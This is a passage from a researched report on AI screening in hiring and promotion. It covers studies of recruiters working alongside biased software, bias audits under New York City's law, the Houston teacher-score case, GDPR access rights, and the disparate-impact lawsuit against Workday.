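No company used either model to choose real applicants. Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, based on similar applicants it did interview. They counted a candidate as good if the company hired them, so any prejudice among the interviewers remains in the measure. For a small group of hires, they also had performance ratings and promotions, and the models' scores seemed to predict these better than the scores of a model trained to copy the recruiters.

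### Denmark's largest job portal

The most direct comparison of people, software and the two together comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, they have started with a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, which they can use or skip before searching themselves. The screen hides names, photos, birth dates and gender.

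Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 27 months of this work, from April 2023 to July 2025. They excluded jobs that several recruiters had handled, which left 58,765. Recruiters used the AI's list for 37,070 of these and skipped it for 21,695. On average, they viewed 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per job. Many people hadn't stated their gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. When this method gave a result, it was right about 99% of the time.

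The table shows women's chance of reaching each stage divided by men's, among everyone whose CV was available that month.

| | Recruiter alone | AI alone | Recruiter with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.69 | – | 0.73 |
| Opened | 0.69 | – | 0.78 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The figure for AI alone is hypothetical. It assumes Jobindex contacted as many people as the recruiter did, but took them straight from the top of the AI's list. For the full list of 100, the ratio was 0.64. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

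The people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards in their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are fairer than either alone, and that seeing the list first may have improved the recruiters' own searches.

But recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job looked. That choice alone could create a difference, because the ratios vary greatly between fields. Among people contacted, the ratio was 0.49 in iron and metal work and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care.

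The paper's figures suggest that the jobs where recruiters used the AI's list did differ from the jobs where they skipped it. The AI produced a list for every job, even if the recruiter ignored it. The top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters used it and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. For the full list, the same calculation gives 0.66 where recruiters used it and 0.61 where they skipped it. Recruiters couldn't have caused these gaps of 0.03 to 0.05, because the software made the lists before they chose whether to use them. The advantage of recruiters with AI over recruiters alone is about the same size (0.854 against 0.813, a gap of 0.041). The paper's text gives 0.063, but in its table that is the gap between recruiters alone and the searches that followed the AI's list. Recruiters with AI may therefore be no fairer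 than recruiters alone.

The finding that recruiters were fairer than the software is more certain, because the two can be compared within the same jobs. In jobs where recruiters skipped the list, they reached 0.81 and the AI would have reached about 0.68. In jobs where they used it, the figures were 0.85 and 0.71.

These ratios don't take qualifications into account. A recruiter may contact mostly men about a plumbing job because most plumbers are men. Comparing people within the same field reduces this problem, and women were still less likely than men to be contacted in 74 of the 87 fields. The study covers only gender. Kaya works for Jobindex, which doesn't know who was hired.

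### People who copied biased advice

An experiment by Wilson and colleagues points the other way. Participants recruited online each completed four tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group the participant was in. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person. All the candidates were men, and their names and student clubs signalled their race.

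The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its bias. The moderate version favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time, a rate based on tests of real models, or favoured the other group equally often. The severe version recommended candidates of only one race. The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 tasks. Participants had to choose three people, so they usually had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose both White candidates.

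| The AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Usually favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, participants' choices weren't significantly different from its recommendations. They resisted severely biased advice slightly. For high-status jobs, the impact ratio was 0.99 without advice, about 0.71 with moderate bias towards White candidates, and about 0.58 with severe bias. Even participants who said afterwards that the advice was poor or unimportant had often followed it.

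Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The four candidates were equally good, so participants could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie without giving up a better candidate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer won't remove bias between similar candidates, but it doesn't show whether people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. The participants also weren't professional recruiters, no one was actually hired, and participants always did the task without advice first.

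### Recruiters who stopped trying

Professional recruiters can also rely too much on software. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 of them to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job, judging candidates only on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the recruiters' judgements could be checked. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had a perfect, good or weaker one and knew how accurate it was.

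Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, followed its advice more automatically and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua argues that checking takes effort, which people make only when they doubt the advice.

Suppose a recruiter checks an AI's assessment of a résumé only when its confidence is below 90%. A weak AI's confidence never reaches 90%, so he checks all 100 résumés and gets every one right. A better AI has 95% confidence in its assessments of 80 résumés. He accepts those without checking, and about four are wrong, so he gets about 96 right in total.

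This example assumes, as Dell'Acqua's model does, that checking always gives the right answer. In the experiment it didn't. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the results as follows:

| | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters with the good AI scored 74.4%, but would have scored 85% if they had always accepted its advice. They must have overruled it on at least one résumé in ten, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. Collins therefore argues that employers should remove people from simple predictions like this one.

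He also doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference between the two groups of recruiters, because it is only one percentage point and the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in accuracy. He is more confident about the finding on time and effort.

### Why the results differ

The Danish recruiters chose a more balanced group than their software recommended, while Wilson and colleagues' participants copied their software's recommendations. No experiment has varied the differences between the two studies one at a time, so any explanation for the contrasting results is partly a guess.

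The difference is partly due to the strength of the bias, since advice that recommends only one race is far more extreme than anything at Jobindex. But participants also copied the moderate version, which would have led to an impact ratio of about 0.73 if they had followed it exactly. The ratio for the Danish software was 0.70. The same bias creates a larger gap when fewer people are selected, and Jobindex contacted 23 people out of many thousands, so the Danish software was probably less biased than the moderate advice despite its lower ratio.

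Masking names may matter less than it seems. It stops recruiters from acting on a preference for men, if nothing else on the CV reveals a person's sex. But it also makes it harder to notice that a list contains too few women, so the Danish recruiters probably weren't correcting the balance on purpose. They may have looked for different qualities than the software selected for.

Danish recruiters who disliked the list could also search the whole database, while Wilson and colleagues' participants could choose only from the five people in front of them. The candidates the recruiters found themselves were the most balanced group in the Danish study.

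The Danish recruiters were doing their own job, could take longer and could see how many of the people they contacted replied positively. The participants in the experiment had four minutes, received a flat fee and never learned whether they had chosen well. The Danish data are consistent with time mattering, since the ratio rose from 0.69 among the CVs that recruiters glanced at to 0.81 among the people they contacted.

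### When a check corrects errors

A reviewer can correct an error only if it is visible. Someone who reads Ruth's interview transcript can see that the software turned her answer into nonsense. But to find that women pass at 0.7 times the men's rate, the employer has to compare the two pass rates, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own.

It also matters which applications the reviewer sees. If a recruiter at the insurer checks only the 40 applicants with the highest scores, she may remove a bad candidate but can't select a good one ranked 180th. Cowgill's experiment was valuable because it included interviews with people whom the algorithm or the human screeners would have rejected. An employer could do something similar by having a person read a random sample of rejected applications every month.

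A reviewer who writes down her judgment before seeing the score gives the employer a second opinion. If she sees the score first, much of her agreement with it may come from having seen it, as it did among Cowgill's screeners. Deciding first takes longer, which removes some of the reason for buying the software.

Even an independent opinion helps only if it is a good one. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had met the applicants and still chose worse than the test. They generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Reviewers' preferences can also undo a fair recommendation. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study in which people chose from lists that an AI had balanced by gender. Their choices became fairer in some professions, but strong preferences remained in others.

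An employer can't tell whether reviewers improve decisions from how often they overrule the software. If they overrule it 2% of the time, the software may be excellent or nobody may be reading the files. The employer could test this by hiding the score from reviewers for a random 200 of 4,000 applicants. If reviewers agree with the software 95% of the time when they see the score but 60% when they don't, the score is influencing many of their decisions. The employer could then follow the applicants on whom they disagreed, as Cowgill did, to see whether the reviewers or the software were right, and compare how often reviewers overrule the software in favour of each group.

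## Why can workers rarely find out that a score was wrong or discriminatory?

An employer can test its software by running thousands of paired résumés through it, or by hiding the scores from some reviewers, but the people being scored can't do either. If the insurer turns Ruth down for promotion, she learns the outcome and perhaps a sentence of explanation. To show that a score was wrong, she would have to know it existed, then see it and the data behind it. To show that it was discriminatory, she would also need to know how her colleagues fared.

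### Finding out that there was a score

Applicants often can't tell whether software judged them. In *People Analytics and Individual Autonomy*, Pedersen (2021) writes that many people don't realise how far profiling already shapes their choices, and few laws oblige an employer to tell them. New York City has had such a law since July 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job adverts of 391 employers for the required notice, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Some of the pages they took for notices told applicants that the company did not use such tools. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

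Newer disclosure laws can be narrow. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has required employers that carry out large layoffs to state in writing whether AI contributed since October 2026. This requirement doesn't help job applicants whom a model ranked low.

A worker who knows which vendor's software was used may still not know whether it produced a score. D.K., the Intuit employee who sought promotion, knew that her interview was on HireVue's platform, but she and HireVue still disagree about whether AI scored it.

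### Seeing the score and the data behind it

Employees who can't see the inputs to a score can't catch even simple mistakes. Humantic AI's software, for example, scored an old LinkedIn profile instead of a new résumé. D.K. had received very little of her personnel file by the time of her complaint, and the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied kept its nine-box ratings secret from staff.

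The employer may not understand the score either. Burrows warns that AI screens can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, and some managers in the OECD survey said they couldn't follow their software's logic.

Americans can see and dispute their credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A pending lawsuit, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, tests whether a vendor that scores applicants must make similar disclosures.

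### What one team's figures can prove

Suppose Ruth does learn how her colleagues fared. Her team has ten men and ten women, and the insurer promotes five of the men and two of the women. The women's promotion rate is 20% and the men's is 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.4, half the 0.8 level below which a ratio counts as a warning sign.

There are 77,520 ways to share seven promotions among ten women and ten men, and all would be equally likely if sex made no difference. Women get two or fewer of the promotions in 13,560 of them, and men get two or fewer in another 13,560. A split at least as uneven as five to two would arise by chance about 35% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, which statisticians use for small groups.

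The same pattern becomes much stronger evidence when it recurs in other teams:

| Teams with this pattern | Promoted men and women | Chance of a gap this large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 35% |
| 2 | 10 of 20 and 4 of 20 | 10% |
| 3 | 15 of 30 and 6 of 30 | 3% |
| 10 | 50 of 100 and 20 of 100 | less than 0.01% |

Ruth can't add the rows together, because only the insurer has the figures for the other teams. She also can't rely on a colleague elsewhere who has noticed the same thing. Even without discrimination, women would be at least this far behind in about five out of 30 such teams, and those are the teams where people would start to ask questions. The insurer could also reply that the men had more experience, and it holds those records too.

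### Traits that nobody recorded

Sometimes even the employer lacks the data needed to detect discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 bias audits that employers and vendors had published under New York's law. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law doesn't require the audits to cover age, and missing age data is also a problem in the lawsuit against Workday.

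Missing data can change the result of a discrimination test. Say a tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the women's pass rate is 0.9 times the men's, but another 500 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's pass rate would be 450 out of 1,500, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 500 were women and the tool passed them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

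Gerchick and colleagues calculated such extremes for the published audits. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. These figures describe what the audits can't rule out, and they don't show that any tool discriminated.

### Vendors, trade secrets and the cost of asking

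If Ruth asks the insurer how the tool works, the insurer may truthfully say it doesn't know, because the vendor usually treats the model as a trade secret. Pedersen notes that this protection helps companies develop new products quickly but also prevents outsiders from verifying that an algorithm is sound. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor an auditor it hires typically has direct access to the vendor's training data. The vendor may know the model thoroughly but not know whom the employer later promoted. An employee who suspects that her score is wrong or discriminatory may therefore need records from both companies, though she has a contract only with her employer.

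She also has to work with the people she is questioning. American law forbids employers to punish anyone for complaining of discrimination, but retaliation has been the most common allegation in charges to the EEOC for more than a decade, and in recent years about half of the charges have included it. Though these are only allegations, they help explain why a person with weak evidence might keep quiet. Applicants may also worry about hurting their chances. The Cornell researchers kept their students from submitting applications to protect them from adverse consequences.

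### Houston's secret teacher scores

Teachers in Houston, Texas, challenged secret scores in court. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains how the scores worked and why the teachers couldn't check them.

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began to rate teachers partly on their pupils' test results. A private software company, SAS, calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. In outline, the system compared how much a teacher's pupils had improved with the state average for that grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to produce an index. Teachers with an index of 2 or higher were rated "well above" average, and those under −2 "well below". An expert for the teachers pointed out that teachers at −1.99 and −2.01 would get different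 ratings even though the difference between their scores is not meaningful.

From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and it set a goal that at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective would leave. Only 20% to 25% of them left in each school year from 2011 to 2014. The district maintained that it did not dismiss anyone on the score alone, but the judge, Stephen Smith, found that the record indicated otherwise. Four teachers, for example, had received letters saying that the school board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them because of their pupils' lack of progress or low value-added scores.

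SAS kept its equations and computer code from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores and that no teacher could reproduce her own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, even though he had far more access to the code than any teacher. The district also acknowledged that mistakes could happen but wouldn't promptly correct them. It told staff that changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to check her own.

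The teachers' union and nine teachers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. A job can count as property if the employee has a legal claim to keep it. Some Houston teachers had contracts that the district could end only for good cause, and the others had a claim to their jobs until their contracts ran out. Smith concluded that the scoring system posed a realistic threat to those claims.

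Smith then considered what process the district owed the teachers. Under earlier rulings, a public school teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith relied mainly on a 1982 case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers after drug tests on their urine. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and the appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for a retest. The Houston teachers had likewise received a general description of EVAAS but no means of testing their scores. Smith thought their position was in one respect stronger than the controllers', because drug testing was an accepted science and scoring teachers was not.

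The district replied that due process couldn't force SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". He did not accept that a score was only one factor and that a hearing officer could ignore it, because the district's goal was to remove teachers with low scores.

Smith dismissed the teachers' claims that the scores were irrational, that the standard was too vague and that the district had violated equal protection. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and the teachers' own expert had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith allowed only the claim about whether teachers could check the calculation to go to trial, but the district settled later in 2017, before a trial was held. It had already stopped using EVAAS in 2016. AFT, the Houston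 teachers' national union, announced that the district had agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge.

Ruth couldn't make the same argument, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts governments and her insurer is a private company. Most private employees in the United States also work "at will", meaning that the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, so they have no legal claim to the job that counts as property. Applicants have even less of a claim. The argument doesn't cover every public sector decision either. In a Tennessee case that Smith discussed, a court held that teachers had no property interest in bonuses that depended on similar SAS scores. The same reasoning would probably apply to most promotions.

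### What Uber and Ola drivers obtained

European law gives private employees stronger rights to information. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, people can ask any company for the personal data it holds on them. If software alone makes a decision with serious effects on them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Drivers for the ride platforms Uber and Ola tested these rights in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases. In one, Uber had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had made the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that this human review was more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation. In the other two cases, the court held that drivers could get information about some of the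 automated systems that affected their work, including Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares, and Ola's estimate of the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court rejected the companies' argument that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data to help their union.

In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber still hadn't adequately explained its decisions to two of them and owed €584,000 in penalties.

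In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the result and how they were used. A complex formula alone is not enough, but it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Ruth, for example, might learn that one more year of experience would have raised her score from 68 to 74.

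The court also treated trade secrets differently from Smith. A company that wants to keep something secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. In Houston, neither the teachers' side nor the district got the whole calculation.

These rights still depend on how much of the decision was automated. In an earlier case, from December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could be an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. This makes it harder for a vendor and an employer to each claim that the other made the decision. But an employer whose recruiters weigh a score against other evidence can argue that the decision was not automated, and the worker would have trouble proving otherwise. Both cases concerned credit, although the same rules apply to employers.

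Access rights are also much better suited to finding errors than to finding discrimination, because each worker has a right to her own data but not to her colleagues'. To calculate an impact ratio, workers would have to request their data individually and pool the answers, as unions and driver groups have tried to do. Twenty successful requests would give them about as much evidence as Ruth has about her team.

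### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers to publish group results. It applies to "automated employment decision tools" that employers use to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion in the city. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

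The audit reports the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not have revealed the age limits that the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

Few employers have published audit reports. The Cornell students found 18 among the 391 employers. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, which contained the 116 audits. They found reports for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

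The other companies didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same software could therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its own process. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool or is ignoring the law. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this uncertainty. The researchers wrote to the employers and received 26 replies, 23 of which said that the law didn't apply. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

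The definition also doesn't reliably identify influential scores. A score can change many decisions without officially outweighing everything else, as the algorithm's recommendations did in Cowgill's experiment.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, but publishing a low ratio could help plaintiffs win much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. In the reports the Cornell team found, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. One would expect this if employers published mainly good results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

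Of the 116 audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, though a single audit can report more than 20 ratios. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

### An agency that waited for complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mostly on complaints from the public, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one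 of the callers to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the data and the auditors' independence.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violations beyond them. Applicants can rarely tell whether an employer used a tool to assess them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so has an interest in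 stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures for the reviews.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division under the commissioner, Sam Levine. It advises companies to list their automated employment tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

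### What a pooled audit can't reveal

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they wouldn't necessarily tell Ruth much about her own employer. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the insurer and four other companies have the same résumé screen:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's insurer | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 |
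| The other four companies | 400 of 800 | 400 of 800 | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 500 of 1,000 | 460 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

The insurer can post the pooled audit, where applicants will see a ratio of 0.92. The insurer's own ratio differs, perhaps because of its higher cut-off or the particular jobs it fills. Pooling over jobs can also hide low ratios, as it did in Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics, where ratios below 0.8 appeared only in individual positions.

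Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audit reports on HireVue tools, and the reports seemed to include results from the same analyses. The reports may have pooled data from several employers, which would be lawful, but an applicant to any of the four would learn little from them about that company.

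For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers usually interview far fewer than half of their applicants. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.16 points, the audit would report a ratio of 0.88 even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth of applicants, where the ratio was 0.76.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect, and that auditors can leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it. When there is too little real data, they can use test data. In one audit that Gerchick and colleagues read, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results couldn't show anything about the tool.

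Ruth asked about a promotion. The law covers promotion tools as well as hiring tools, but Gerchick and colleagues found no audits that dealt only with promotion.

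## What happens when someone challenges a decision in law?

If Ruth sues the insurer, her lawyer can demand records that she could never get by asking, in a stage American lawyers call discovery. These can include the promotion figures for every team, the scores and sometimes the vendor's own documents. But a judge will allow discovery only if her complaint already contains enough facts to make discrimination plausible, and she has to find those facts without the records.

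Few rejected applicants can show that anyone meant to discriminate against them, so lawsuits over hiring software mostly rely on disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent.

### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

Ruth has to file a charge with the EEOC before she can sue under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. She usually has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state. That period normally starts when she learns of the decision, even if she doesn't know that a score played a part in it.

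The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a ruling in the case against Workday, lists what a plaintiff then has to prove: a significant effect on a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between them. Ruth can't just complain that the insurer hires few women. She would have to point to a practice such as the résumé screen in the earlier example, where the impact ratio was 0.6. Courts often treat a gap as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, and the gap in that example meets this standard. The insurer couldn't defend the screen by saying it made up the difference at the interview stage, because the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that a fair overall result doesn't excuse a discriminatory stage. If the software mixes its criteria so thoroughly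 that nobody can separate them, the statute lets her treat the whole process as one practice.

The burden of proof then moves to the insurer, which has to show that the screen is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", for example with evidence that analysts who scored higher settle claims more accurately. A vendor's study of call-centre staff would probably not be enough, because it covers a different job.

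Even if the insurer proves this, Ruth can still win by showing that another practice would serve the insurer equally well with less effect on women, and that the insurer refuses to adopt it. The vendor may have trained a second version of the model that is just as accurate but passes 26 of the 100 women, which would raise the ratio to 0.87. That version would be on the vendor's computers, so Ruth would need discovery to learn that it exists.

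If she wins, the court can order the insurer to change the screen and pay her lost wages and legal fees. Federal law allows punitive damages and damages for distress only when the discrimination was intentional. One applicant's lost wages may not cover the cost of a statistician, so lawyers prefer to bring these claims for a large group.

Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), the employer only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the insurer's screen favours recent software certificates, which fewer older applicants hold. The insurer would only have to show that asking for the certificates was reasonable, whereas if the screen lowered women's pass rate, it would have to show that they were necessary. This difference matters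 in the Workday case, where the age claim has advanced furthest.

### What the federal government stopped doing

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The EEOC had earlier filed a brief supporting the applicant who sued Workday, but it later deleted the guidance on hiring software that the brief relied on. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency would close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

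The order binds federal agencies but not courts. Ruth could still file her charge, wait for the EEOC's permission to sue and go to court herself, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. But she would lose the agency's help. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit, and one of its commissioners can start an investigation without a worker's complaint. That power matters most when applicants don't know that software scored them. The agency can still pursue intentional discrimination, so it could still act against a rule like the one it alleged at iTutorGroup.

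States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that its automated lending model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. The case concerned loans, and no court ruled on the allegations, but a state could bring a similar case against an employer. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and named Colorado's as an example. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and an ordinary discrimination statute that also covers software would be harder to challenge than an AI law.

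### Can the vendor be liable?

Mobley v. Workday will test much of this law. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruiting software and been rejected every time. According to his complaint, he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour later. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise with much the same requirements as the contract role he already held there, and was rejected the following month.

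In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that the discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that, as a software company, it was neither.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, which employers traditionally do themselves, and that it made no difference that software did the work instead of a person.

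At the hearing, Lin described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling its customers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable.

Lin also said that Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software only applied criteria an employer had chosen, because it would then be no different from a spreadsheet. Under her reasoning, a vendor is probably not liable as an agent if its product applies the insurer's two-year experience rule, but it may be if its trained model recommends candidates. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for its customers, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

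At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling decided only that the case could continue. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies the claims. In June 2026 it told Reuters that its tools look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability", according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This would answer a claim of intentional discrimination better than one of disparate impact, since proxies for those traits could still disadvantage a group.

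Mobley's record of rejections is weak evidence either way. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals for Workday Recruiting at more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays another Reuters report. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, only about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would be rejected every time by chance. But popular office jobs attract far more applicants. If one application in 100 succeeds, more than a third of them would be rejected every time.

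### A collective of applicants over 40

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action under the ADEA, a group case that each person has to choose to join. By then, four other applicants over 40 had supported Mobley's motion, each saying they had submitted hundreds of applications and got almost no interviews.

Lin held that the applicants had enough in common because all had allegedly competed on unequal terms under one system. She defined a member as someone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

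Workday argued that nobody fitted this description because it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a job advert with those in an application and tells the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a person rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, and told the two sides to work out where the cut-off should be.

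Workday also objected to the potential size of the group. It calculated that employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." Members also did not have to show that they were qualified for the jobs, since the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect whether they received any money.

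Lin's ruling was provisional. The test at this stage is only a little stricter than plausibility, and passing it mainly means that the court sends people a notice about the case. Workday could ask Lin to reconsider once the two sides had exchanged evidence.

### The rulings of 2026

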